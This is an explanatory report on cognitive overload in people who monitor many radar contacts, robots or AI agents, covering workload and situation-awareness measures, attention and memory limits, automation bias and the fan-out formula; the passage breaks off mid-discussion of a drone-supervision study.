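# Cognitive overload in people who monitor many contacts or automated agents at once

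## What operator overload is and how it is measured

Operator overload occurs when a job demands more attention, memory or time than the operator has, so that they miss things, act late or misjudge what they see. An operator is anyone who watches or supervises, such as a sonar analyst, a nurse watching a bank of heart monitors, or a programmer supervising several AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little human input between steps). Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, largely out of concern for pilots of automated aircraft.

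One example of operator overload comes from *Supporting dynamic change detection*, which describes an experiment at Université Laval that simulated the work of tactical coordinators aboard Canadian frigates. Over four minutes, 27 aircraft cross a radar screen, at most ten at a time. The operator checks five facts about each one, such as its altitude and origin, and marks it as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile. The operator must also judge how soon each hostile aircraft will arrive and fire at it, with only one missile in the air at once. The aircraft change 33 times, or about once every seven seconds. Most of these changes are harmless, but eight are critical because they turn an aircraft hostile. The colour on the screen shows only the operator's own earlier judgement, so a green dot stays green after the aircraft has become a threat, and the only visible clue is a change of speed or direction.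 The 26 students who used the ordinary display missed 13% of the critical changes, about one in every four-minute scenario. They had never looked at some of the aircraft they missed, and had looked at others without noticing the change, which psychologists call change blindness.

Changes are even harder to detect when several happen at once. In *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* (2008), a study of a military map, participants detected 79.6% of changes that happened alone and 69.3% of the same changes when two others accompanied them. Simultaneity therefore lowered the detection rate for each change by about ten percentage points. Participants detected all three changes in a set only 37% of the time, mainly because this required three successful detections. If each detection had an independent 69.3% chance, they would detect all three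 33% of the time.

### The basic terms

Each aircraft on that radar is a contact, an object that a sensor has detected and that the operator must locate, identify and follow. A contact's record on the display is called a track. In a submarine, the contacts are mostly other vessels. *Augmenting complex and dynamic performance through mindfulness-based cognitive training* describes how the operator combines sonar and other sensor data into a "solution" for each contact, an estimate of its position and movement.

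Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for automated systems, watches them and steps in when needed. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides it into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. An operator who is diagnosing one machine has less attention left for monitoring the others. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) describes such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban transit, deep-sea robotics and patient monitoring.

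Workload has no settled definition. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions. The most useful one for this report treats workload as the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up, so overload begins when demand exceeds capacity. That capacity is probably divided, however. According to psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources, as do spatial and verbal thinking. A driver can therefore listen to directions more easily than read them.

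Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. The standard account, which Mica Endsley published in 1995, has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. Each can fail separately on the radar watch. Perception fails when the operator does not see an aircraft turn towards the ship. Comprehension fails when the operator sees the turn but does not recheck the aircraft, and so goes on treating it as harmless. Projection fails when the operator knows that two aircraft are hostile but does not foresee that the second will arrive while the only missile is in flight towards the first. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, note objections that the levels oversimplify processes that run together, and that the term is merely a label for a mixture of mental activities, but the model remains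 the basis of most measurement.

### Three demands that look alike

People use the word "monitoring" for at least three kinds of work. All three appear in the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simplified cockpit tasks that researchers have used for some thirty years. In the US Army version, which Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) present in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, the operator watches four lights and presses a button when one comes on, retunes a radio when a spoken message requires it, and keeps two fuel tanks level by switching eight pumps, some of which fail along the way. (There is also a steering task with a joystick.)

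Monitoring the lights means watching for rare events. Each response takes only a moment, but it is hard to still be paying attention when an event occurs. People tend to miss more events the longer they watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

With the radio, requests can queue up, and the limit is time. One of Wickens's definitions of workload, the time a task requires divided by the time available, fits this case. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds. If one arrives every 30 seconds, the operator is busy two-thirds of the time and keeps up, though some requests wait when several arrive close together. If one arrives every 15 seconds, the ratio is 1.33 and the backlog grows for as long as that rate lasts, however alert the operator is. Estimates of fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise effectively, start from this kind of arithmetic.

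The fuel system requires the operator to know what each part is doing, remember which pump feeds which tank, and update this knowledge whenever a pump fails. The load depends on how many parts there are, how they affect one another and how often they change, and it can be heavy even when nobody is asking the operator for anything.

Since the limits differ, a person can be well within capacity on one demand and far beyond it on another. An operator with ten reliable drones might immediately answer the one request that arrives each hour, yet have no idea where most of the drones are heading. Fast responses are therefore poor evidence that an operator understands the whole scene. Another operator might understand three machines perfectly but fall behind because all three need help in the same minute. Automation can increase one demand while reducing another. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal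 an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments* (Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues, 2025) describes control rooms in which operators have ever more systems to track and ever less to do by hand, so the same job carries a risk of both overload and boredom.

### Measuring performance and workload

The most direct measures are detection rate (the share of events the operator notices) and response time. Both depend on a rule about what counts as a miss. In the Laval simulation, operators did not have to report changes. The researchers counted a change as missed if the operator took no action on the newly hostile aircraft within 15 seconds, so a student who noticed the threat but was busy elsewhere for 16 seconds would have been counted as missing it.

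Operators can also score well while under strain. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, point out that operators may keep their accuracy steady by trying harder or narrowing their attention, and that visible errors may appear only after demands have built up. Performance may also suffer in a part of the job that the score doesn't cover. A second group of 25 Laval students had a running log beside the radar that listed every change. They missed 14.9% of critical changes, not reliably more than the 13.2% missed by the group without the log, but hostile aircraft hit their ship more often.

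Researchers who want to know what the work costs the operator usually ask, and mostly they ask with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, built this questionnaire on the results of 16 experiments. The operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, own performance, effort and frustration. In the original procedure the operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of these and picks the more relevant of each. The number of times an item wins is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

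workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15.

Many researchers now skip the weights and take a plain average. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared the two methods and found that neither was consistently better. The questionnaire is very popular. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, a leading venue for human-computer interaction research, used it.

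NASA-TLX scores rise with task difficulty. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* compares 19 articles, in which easy versions of the cockpit task battery averaged 25.3 and hard versions 62.8. No one can say which score means "too much" workload. Hart looked for such a "redline" and concluded that the field was a long way from having one, because people rate a task relative to whatever else they have just done. The scale's intervals are also uneven, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. Babaei and colleagues mention two groups who only waited and still scored 12.0 and 14.8.

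A more serious weakness is that ratings often don't match performance. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) compiled ten performance results from demanding tasks. People who reported a higher workload performed reliably worse in only four of them, and the strongest correlation, −0.35, accounts for about an eighth of the variation between people. Poor performance can also raise the ratings, since doing badly makes a task feel harder. Dull monitoring may feel exhausting even when performance looks fine. People normally fill in the form after the task, so it cannot show when they were overloaded. Vogl and colleagues instead prompt the operator for a single rating from 1 to 10 at set intervals, which they call an imperfect solution.

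A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The operator does the main job along with something simple, such as switching off an alarm. Slower responses to the alarm suggest that the main job is leaving less spare capacity, and they can reveal this while performance on the main job is still steady. But the extra task adds to the operator's workload, and some operators will neglect it. Multiple resource theory implies that the method can also miss a heavy visual load, because a task that relies on hearing may show ample spare capacity in an operator whose eyes are fully occupied.

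Physiological signals can be recorded continuously without questioning the operator, which makes them attractive for real control rooms. They include electrical activity in the brain (EEG), blood oxygen in the outer brain (fNIRS), heart rhythm, skin conductance and eye movements. But they are hard to interpret. Dybvik and colleagues had 30 people play Tetris at several levels of difficulty while also switching off alarms. Brain activation rose with workload up to a threshold and then fell, possibly because players tired or gave up, so a low reading could come from someone at ease or from someone overwhelmed. Heart and skin signals barely differed between the conditions. Studies also disagree on whether some signals rise or fall with workload. Slow "theta" waves at the front of the brain usually strengthen as tasks get harder, yet Xiao and colleagues found weaker ones in people who reported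 more workload. Matthews and colleagues cite work in which the readings of five physiological sensors were largely independent of people's own ratings and of one another. For robots under remote control, one paper's title gives its finding: *Performance metrics outperform physiological indicators in robotic teleoperation workload assessment*.

### Testing situation awareness

Workload scores do not show whether an operator knows what is happening. Hart found some studies in which workload and situation awareness rose together, some in which one fell as the other rose, and some in which they were unrelated. In a review of 14 earlier reviews, Moens and colleagues report that operators' ratings of their own awareness mostly fail to match their tested knowledge and seem to reflect confidence instead.

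Researchers can instead ask operators questions with right and wrong answers. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the displays and ask, for example, where the contacts are, which are threats and which will arrive first. They then compare the answers with the actual state of the simulation. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), operators keep working with the displays visible. Researchers ask one question at a time, let operators delay answering until they have a free moment, and record speed as well as accuracy.

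SAGAT has the better record of detecting expected differences between conditions. Moens and colleagues report that it did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that applied it as intended, compared with 64% for SPAM. These percentages are meaningful only if the expected differences were real. Reviewers disagree about how much the freezes disturb the work, although none of the 11 studies that checked found harm to performance or workload, while 6 of 15 did for SPAM. A bigger problem is that nobody can freeze a real ship or hospital ward. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* reports a compromise from a military exercise, in which questions popped up on staff computers at two fixed times a day. But fixed times are predictable, and SAGAT relies on unpredictable timing to guard against bias. SPAM suits live work better, but operators who postpone a question until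 things calm down are not tested while they are overloaded. SPAM scores also vary with workload, which makes it harder to tell a lack of awareness from a lack of time.

### What different studies can establish

Different kinds of study support different conclusions about overload. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions, such as how many machines one person could serve if each needed a minute's help every ten minutes, but not whether people and machines behave that way. Laboratory experiments are the best source on causes, because researchers can assign people to conditions at random and change one thing at a time, as they did with the log at Laval. But experiments are less realistic. The participants are often students, the watch may last four minutes, and missing a threat has no real consequences, so a percentage from such a study should not be applied directly to a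 professional crew.

Field exercises use trained people and real equipment, but organisers can rarely repeat them or run a comparison group. Accident investigators can reconstruct in detail how an operator lost track and what followed. They cannot estimate how likely such a failure is, because they seldom examine equally busy shifts that ended well. Surveys and interviews reach many people in real jobs and record how the work feels to them, but people cannot report events they did not notice. Work records, such as alarm logs or histories of code changes, cover months of actual behaviour but contain little about what the operator understood at the time. The people who choose to run ten agents at once may also differ from those who run two.

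## How an operator loses track of many things at once

People see fine detail only in a small area around the point where they are looking. An operator with many contacts therefore has to look at them in turn, and knows only what each contact was doing when they last looked at it. In the simplest case, the operator loses track because a contact changes while they are looking elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of scanning

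Suppose an operator checks 12 contacts in a fixed order and spends 5 seconds on each, so one round takes a minute. If a contact turns just after the operator has moved on, the operator may not see it for 55 seconds, the time it takes to check the other eleven. If changes are equally likely at any moment, the average delay before the operator sees one is about 25 seconds. The operator can miss a brief signal completely. One that lasts 20 seconds has a 58% chance of starting and ending while the operator is checking other contacts.

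With 24 contacts, the round takes two minutes. The longest unseen period rises to 115 seconds, the average delay rises to about 55 seconds, and the operator has a 79% chance of missing the 20-second signal. Cutting each look to 2.4 seconds would bring the longest unseen period back to 55 seconds, but that may be too short to read a contact's course and compare it with its earlier course.

The number of contacts is a poor guide to the operator's load, because some contacts take longer to check than others. Suppose there are 12 contacts again, but one takes 30 seconds because the operator has to work out what it is. The round grows to 85 seconds, and each of the other eleven can go unseen for 80 seconds. If four of the 12 are this difficult, a round takes 160 seconds, which is longer than a round of 24 easy ones.

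Checking aircraft in a fixed order would not work in the frigate simulation at Université Laval, where up to ten aircraft were on the screen and operators had 15 seconds to act on one that turned hostile. To be sure of reaching each aircraft in time, they would have had to keep every look under 1.7 seconds, which is too short to check five facts or fire a missile. Operators in such jobs therefore have to choose where to look.

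### Choosing where to look

In the 1960s the human factors researcher John Senders asked how often an ideal observer would look at each of several instruments. He had students watch a bank of dials whose pointers moved unpredictably and press a switch whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Some pointers moved faster than others, which Senders described by their bandwidth, the highest frequency in a pointer's movement, in cycles per second (Hz). A theorem from communications engineering states that reconstructing a signal requires sampling it at a rate of at least twice its bandwidth. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz therefore needs about one look per second.

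Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's Models of Visual Sampling Behavior*, show how this leads to a budget. The share of the operator's time that a dial needs is

T = 2 × W × D,

where W is the dial's bandwidth and D is the length of a look in seconds. With looks of 0.3 seconds, the 0.48 Hz dial takes up about 29% of the operator's time. The shares of all the dials add up, and once the total passes 1 the operator cannot keep up, whatever the order of looking. (Real operators will reach their limit earlier, because they cannot time their looks perfectly.)

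In an experiment by Senders, five students watched four dials for an hour a day on 30 days. How often they looked at a dial rose almost linearly with its bandwidth, by 2.44 looks per second for each extra Hz, compared with the 2 that the sampling theorem requires. When five other students watched six dials, the relationship was less regular and the slope was only about 0.6. They looked at the fastest dial about half as often as the theorem requires and at the slowest about three times as often. Yet the total bandwidth was 1.2 Hz on both panels, so the theoretical load was the same if all looks lasted equally long. Senders suspected that people forgot where the slow pointers were and kept going back to check.

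Because these experiments were small, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, repeated the six-dial version with 86 students and a modern eye tracker. They found nearly the same shallow slope. The students tended to look at a dial when its pointer was moving fast or was close to the limit, rather than at regular intervals. They divided their attention better when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel.

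Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested whether people use peripheral vision to tell that a pointer is moving fast before they look at it. They had 33 students do the task both normally and with every dial hidden except the one they were looking at. The students caught 46.8% of the crossings with the full view and 31.1% with the restricted one, which also removed most of their preference for fast dials. So some of what looked like a learned sense of which dials mattered was probably a response to movement in peripheral vision. However, Senders's students had up to 30 hours to learn, while these students watched one-minute videos in which the dials kept changing places. The detection rates are low partly because a pointer crossed its limit about once a second and a key press counted only if it came within half a second of the crossing.

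Christopher Wickens, the psychologist behind multiple resource theory, built bandwidth into a broader model called SEEV, after its four factors:

attention to a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value,

with a weight on each term. On a radar watch, a flashing symbol is salient, and a second screen that requires a turn of the head costs effort. Expectancy is how often the operator thinks something will change there, and value is how much it would matter to miss it. The model predicts trained people's looking quite well. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and the way pilots divided their attention across a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit. For experts, expectancy and value alone often predict attention about as well as all four factors.

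Relying on expectation is efficient, and it becomes unavoidable when there is enough to watch. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (*Looking for trouble*, 2013) recorded the eye movements of two police camera operators in Dundee during ordinary shifts. The operators had about 100 camera feeds on a wall of monitors, but spent over 90% of their time looking at a single screen where they could call up one camera at a time. They chose cameras covering nightclubs at night but rarely in the morning. Operators who search this way are least likely to see trouble in places where they do not expect it. The study cannot show how much the operators missed, because it covered only two people and recorded 15 minutes per shift.

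### Looking without noticing

Researchers can easily produce the change blindness that affected the Laval students. In a 1997 experiment, the psychologist Ronald Rensink and colleagues alternated two versions of a photograph with a very brief blank between them. People often needed many seconds to find a large difference. Without the blank they found it almost at once, because the change produced a flicker of movement that drew the eye. The blank hides that movement, and so does looking away. An operator who returns to a contact therefore has to compare what is there now with a memory of what was there before.

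Professionals miss changes too. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 studies in which pilots in realistic simulators faced unexpected events, such as another aircraft appearing on the runway. The pilots missed 48% of the events that were the first surprise of an experiment and 29% of later surprises, when they knew that things could go wrong. Only events outside the window showed this improvement, with the miss rate falling from 50% to 23%. For events on the instruments, it stayed at 41%.

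Pilots also missed events while looking in the right direction. Those with a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the forward view so that the pilot need not look down, missed 36% of the unexpected events outside, compared with 27% for those without. These comparisons are rough because the studies differed in more than one way. Predictions from a version of SEEV extended to cover noticing had a correlation of 0.73 with the miss rates, which accounts for about half the variation between conditions.

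### Following several moving objects

*Tracking multiple independent targets* (Pylyshyn and Storm, 1988) showed that people can follow a few moving objects at once, although scanning models assume that they attend to one thing at a time. Seven students kept their eyes on the centre of a screen with ten identical crosses. One to five of the crosses flashed to mark them as targets, then all ten moved randomly for 7 to 15 seconds. The students had to press a key if a target briefly turned into a square, but not if another cross did. Since all the crosses looked the same, they could succeed only by following the targets throughout. Even with five targets, they responded correctly to 85.6% of the target changes. In a second experiment, the students got 87% right, while Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that someone who switched attention rapidly from one target to the next would get no more than about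 40%. They concluded that vision has a small number of "pointers" that stick to moving objects in parallel.

Researchers have largely given up the idea that people can track a fixed number of objects, once put at four or five. In *How many objects can you track?*, Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) report that people can follow up to eight objects if they move slowly enough, but only one if it moves very fast. Capacity also falls when objects crowd together. Holcombe (2023) explains in *Attending to Moving Objects* that the left and right halves of the visual field each have their own limit, so five targets on one side of a screen are harder to follow than five spread across both.

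Researchers still disagree about whether speed makes tracking harder by using up attention directly or by bringing objects close to one another more often, so that people confuse them. Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), in *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, recorded brain activity in 17 people who tracked four discs among eight. They identified all four in 97% of trials at the slowest speed and 82% at the fastest. But in the trials they got right, the extra brain response to the targets did not weaken with speed, whereas in earlier work it had weakened as the number of targets rose. This suggests that adding targets leaves less attention for each one, while raising speed makes the same amount of attention less likely to be enough.

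On a real watch, this limit probably matters little for ships. A ship doing 20 knots takes two hours to cross a display that covers 40 nautical miles, and the display normally labels it. The operator's problem is noticing such slow movement rather than keeping up with it. The limit matters more for a crowd on a video feed or a swarm of small, unlabeled drones. Even an operator who can follow the objects may lose track of which is which. *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* describes people who tracked their targets successfully but were poor at recalling which target was which. A supervisor could similarly follow four drones and forget which one was low on fuel.

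### Holding the rest in memory

An operator has to rely on memory for what they know about contacts that are out of view. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller pointed out that people can repeat back a list of about seven digits or words, "plus or minus two". He stressed that the unit is a chunk, meaning anything the person already knows as a single item, so a familiar abbreviation counts as one chunk instead of three or four. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments designed to stop people from silently repeating or grouping the items, and concluded that the underlying limit is about four chunks, with a range of three to five.

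The lower number comes partly from a 1997 experiment in which Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people some coloured squares for a tenth of a second, took them away for about a second and then showed them again, sometimes with one colour changed. People were nearly perfect at spotting whether a colour had changed with up to three squares, and got steadily worse from four upwards. Psychologists still argue about whether memory has a few fixed slots or a single resource that stores each item less precisely as the number grows. In either case, an operator is unlikely to remember the exact course and speed of a dozen contacts.

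Forgetting makes the scanning problem worse. In the earlier example, the operator came back to each contact within 55 seconds and noticed any change on that visit. Suppose instead that the operator often forgets a contact's previous course, and so recognises a turn on only half of the visits. The average delay then rises from about 25 seconds to about 85, because each missed turn adds another full round. Showing each contact's recent path as a trail would avoid much of this delay, since the operator could see the turn without remembering the earlier course.

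### Switching, interruptions and pressure

Moving from one contact to the next also takes time, which the example left out. In laboratory experiments published in 1995, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell had people switch predictably between two simple tasks, classifying letters and classifying digits. People responded more slowly immediately after a switch, typically by a couple of tenths of a second, and some of this delay remained even when they had plenty of time to prepare.

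In supervision, operators usually lose more time picking up a half-finished task. They have to remember what they were doing and find out what has happened since. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton called the time this takes the resumption lag, and in their experiments in the early 2000s it was a few seconds. They also found that people resumed faster if they had a few seconds' warning before the interruption. If reorienting takes 2 seconds per contact, the round of 12 grows from 60 seconds to 84. The actual time in a given job is uncertain because it depends on how complicated the task is and how long the operator has been away.

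One possible remedy is a written list of what changed while the operator was busy. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), includes such a list among aids for recovering from interruptions. But the running log at Laval did not help, perhaps because it gave operators one more thing to look at.

People under pressure take in less of the scene. In 1959 J. A. Easterbrook reviewed earlier experiments and proposed that as people become more aroused they use fewer cues, dropping the peripheral ones first. This can help if the dropped cues are irrelevant. In 1971 Gershon Weltman and colleagues put people in a pressure chamber and led them to believe they were on a simulated dive, although the chamber's pressure never changed. They did as well as others on a task in the centre of their vision but noticed fewer lights at the edge.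 Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in airline pilots, who decided faster but less accurately under time pressure because they did not use all the information available.

In real work, it is hard to tell whether stress has narrowed someone's attention or they have sensibly chosen to concentrate. In *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* (Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues, 2021), 61 anaesthesiologists wore eye trackers while putting a simulated patient to sleep. While ventilating the patient through a mask, they spent between a quarter and a third of their time looking at the monitors. While inserting a breathing tube, they looked at the patient more than 90% of the time and at the monitors less than 1%. The patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 during the insertion, and the doctors' awareness of such events was generally low. Senior doctors looked at the monitors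 no more than junior ones. But inserting a breathing tube requires looking down the patient's throat, so the study does not show that stress was responsible. Whatever the cause, it would help to have a second person watch the monitors or to have the heart rate read aloud.

### Long, quiet watches

An operator can also lose track when almost nothing is happening. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why airborne radar operators missed submarines, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test, and he published the results in 1948. For two hours, people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step, which they had to report. They caught about 85% of the double steps in the first half-hour and fewer than 75% in the second. After that, performance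 declined only slightly.

Many later experiments have found this vigilance decrement, but its cause is still in dispute. One view is that watching for rare events is hard work that wears out attention, which fits the finding that people rate it as demanding. Another is that the task is so dull that the mind wanders. Part of the decline may also occur because people learn that events are rare and want stronger evidence before they report one. Most jobs offer more variety than Mackworth's clock, so his percentages do not apply to a control room.

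In the SEEV model, operators look less often at places where they expect nothing to happen, so the contact that has been quiet for five hours gets the fewest looks. This is another reason they may miss rare events. Adding staff to the watch or shortening each person's turn would help with fatigue but would not change what operators expect.

### Why automation can make things worse

Automation often helps with overload. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which operators had to find and shoot at targets while looking after a robot vehicle. When the vehicle could partly drive itself, the operators had more attention left for the targets. But operators still have to watch the automation, which people don't do very well.

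The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of the problem. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an odd collection of tasks that were too difficult to automate. The operator also has to check that the automation is working, which is a vigilance task of the kind Mackworth had shown people do badly. When the automation fails, the operator must take over with little practice and little recent contact with the process. Bainbridge added that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the fewest chances to practise on the job.

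The difficulty of taking over from automation is known as the out-of-the-loop effect. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an automated adviser, then switched it off. People who had left the decisions entirely to the adviser then took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and they understood the situation less well even though they had seen the same information.

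*Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) offers weaker evidence that robots can have the same effect on their supervisors. Pairs of students supervised eight small robots that moved objects into place. In one condition, one student in each pair could only say where an object should go, and the robots worked out how to carry it there. These students had less to do than their partners and generally ranked this condition as less demanding than one in which they had full control. Patel and Pinciroli concluded that these students were out of the loop, but based this on the students' own rankings and a record of their activity. They did not test whether the students could take over after a failure.

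Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the aid has raised no alarm. In an experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarise, people ran a simulated plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid improved their diagnoses and their performance on a second task, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of them followed it. Those who had used the highest level of automation also did worse when they returned to manual work. The researchers recommended a medium level of automation wherever people need to keep up their manual skills.

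Checking a machine that has been right a thousand times is usually a waste of time, and an operator with 20 machines has to save time somewhere, so laziness is not the whole explanation. It makes sense for a supervisor to look less at reliable machines for the same reason that Senders's ideal observer looked less at slow dials. But when a reliable machine does fail, the failure is a complete surprise, and pilots missed such events about half the time.

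### Is the limit "about seven" or "about four"?

None of the experiments behind these numbers involved supervising anything. Miller's seven came from people repeating lists that they could no longer see or hear. The "about four" comes from people remembering items that had disappeared, or following identical objects that moved at random. Writers on robotics sometimes treat the numbers as limits on supervision anyway. Patel and Pinciroli, for example, write that systems of many robots often exceed what one person can grasp, which they put at seven entities, plus or minus two.

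Studies of supervision have found different limits. In one that Chen and colleagues describe, people could manage up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance declined, and studies of air traffic controllers put the limit at about 17 aircraft. Other studies found lower limits for drones, especially when the operator had to do more of the control by hand. That the limit depends so heavily on how much the machines can do for themselves suggests that memory alone doesn't set it. People can also miss events when they monitor fewer than seven items. Eisma and colleagues' students caught fewer than half of the crossings on six dials, even with the full view.

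The difference arises mainly because a display shows much of what the operator would otherwise have to remember. A controller with 17 aircraft does not need to memorise their altitudes, because the display shows each altitude next to its aircraft. The controller needs to know which aircraft to look at next and what to look for. This works only if the display is up to date, and the colours on the Laval radar were out of date.

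A good grouping of objects can also increase the number a person follows. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* puts the usual tracking limit at three or four objects or clusters, and an operator who thinks in convoys can treat twelve ships in three convoys as three items. But the operator may stop checking the members of each group and miss one ship slowing down, because the convoy as a whole may still look normal.

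Memory limits apply when operators must keep in mind information that the display does not show. An operator may have to compare five agents whose details are on separate screens, return to a plan after an interruption, or work out how several contacts will affect one another ten minutes from now. Someone might therefore be able to supervise 16 machines that rarely interact but struggle with five that interact often.

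## Calculating how many agents one person can handle

An operator who can help only one agent at a time will run out of time if there are enough agents, even if the operator has a good memory. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers devised a formula for the number of agents one operator can handle, known as fan-out. The formula needs only two measurements, but real operators often handle fewer agents than it gives.

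### The fan-out formula

The two measurements are neglect time, which is how long an agent works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must attend to it before leaving it alone again. Suppose the neglect time is 120 seconds and the interaction time is 20 seconds. After helping one agent, the operator has 120 seconds before it needs help again, enough to help six others for 20 seconds each. The operator can therefore keep seven agents going:

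fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7.

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result from the share of attention each robot demands. Each agent in the example occupies the operator for 20 seconds of every 140-second cycle, or one-seventh of the time, so seven agents take up all of the operator's time.

This is a best case, in which the agents are identical, they need help at evenly spaced moments, and the operator always notices at once and never takes a break. Even then, an operator with seven agents would be busy all the time.

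Neglect time also depends on the lowest effectiveness considered acceptable. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot's effectiveness as declining after the operator looks away, and neglect time ends when effectiveness falls below a chosen minimum. A higher minimum shortens neglect time and lowers fan-out. A designer can raise fan-out by slowing the robots down, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the team may then get less done.

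Interaction time includes the time an operator spends choosing which robot to help, finding out what situation it is in, planning what it should do, and giving it the command. Better controls mainly shorten the last step, which Olsen and Goodrich think is rarely the longest.

### A test with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested the idea with a simulated search. Eight people raced one another to find ten targets in a maze, using up to 18 robots each. They directed a robot by dragging its goal across the screen, and could see only the areas that robots had already visited. Olsen and Wood offered cash prizes because some paid participants in earlier trials hadn't tried very hard.

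The robots came in three types. Simple robots stopped at any obstacle, bouncing robots tried to get around it, and planning robots worked out a path past any obstacles within sensor range. Olsen and Wood deliberately supplied more robots than anyone could use and measured fan-out as the average number in motion.

| Robot type | Fan-out with 35% obstacles | Fan-out with 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
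| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out also depended on the robots' speed. Tripling the speed of the simple robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, which means people could not keep even one moving all the time.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this gave times that were too long, because people redirected robots before they got stuck and did not trust them with distant goals. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops or gets another command, and divided it by interaction time to get fan-out. If a robot keeps working while the operator instructs it, activity time equals neglect time plus interaction time, and the two formulas agree. If the robot stands still during the instruction, the "plus one" disappears, and only six of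 the seven agents in the example are working at any moment.

The researchers could not observe interaction time directly, since much of it is thinking, so they estimated it by dividing activity time by the measured fan-out. They then checked whether the estimate was the same for all three types, as it should be if the controls were the same. In the denser maze the estimates were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no reliable difference.

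This is a weaker confirmation than it appears. The average number of robots in motion equals the rate of commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot moving, so dividing activity time by fan-out always gives the average time between commands. Olsen and Wood found that people gave commands at about the same pace whichever robots they had, so robots that ran longer on each command raised fan-out roughly in proportion. But when the maze no longer fitted on the screen and people had to scroll, the time between commands rose by 46% for the simple robots and by about 25% for the others.

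*Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) credits Olsen and Wood's study with finding a plateau at about eight robots, but Olsen and Wood reported no such result. They explained, with a graph, how to measure fan-out by adding robots until performance stopped improving, but they chose a different method because testing every team size would take too many runs. Their measured fan-out values range from 0.89 to 9.09, depending on the robots and the maze.

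### Adding waiting time

An agent that needs help does not always get it immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguish three reasons. The operator may be working out what the agent should do, may be busy with another agent, or may not have noticed that the agent needs anything. Interaction time already includes the time spent working out what to do, so they add only the time spent in the queue and the time before the operator notices:

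fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1.

In the earlier example, 20 seconds of waiting per cycle reduces the number of agents one person can handle from 7 to 4 (120 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 4).

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits by having 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated drones attacking targets on a schedule. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone did one 30-minute session with seven such events and another with 13.

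The schedule display had four versions, each used by three people. The first was a table of text, and the second was a graphical timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to avoid them. The fourth used management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects in time. The computer armed and fired the weapons itself, and the operator had 30 seconds to stop it.

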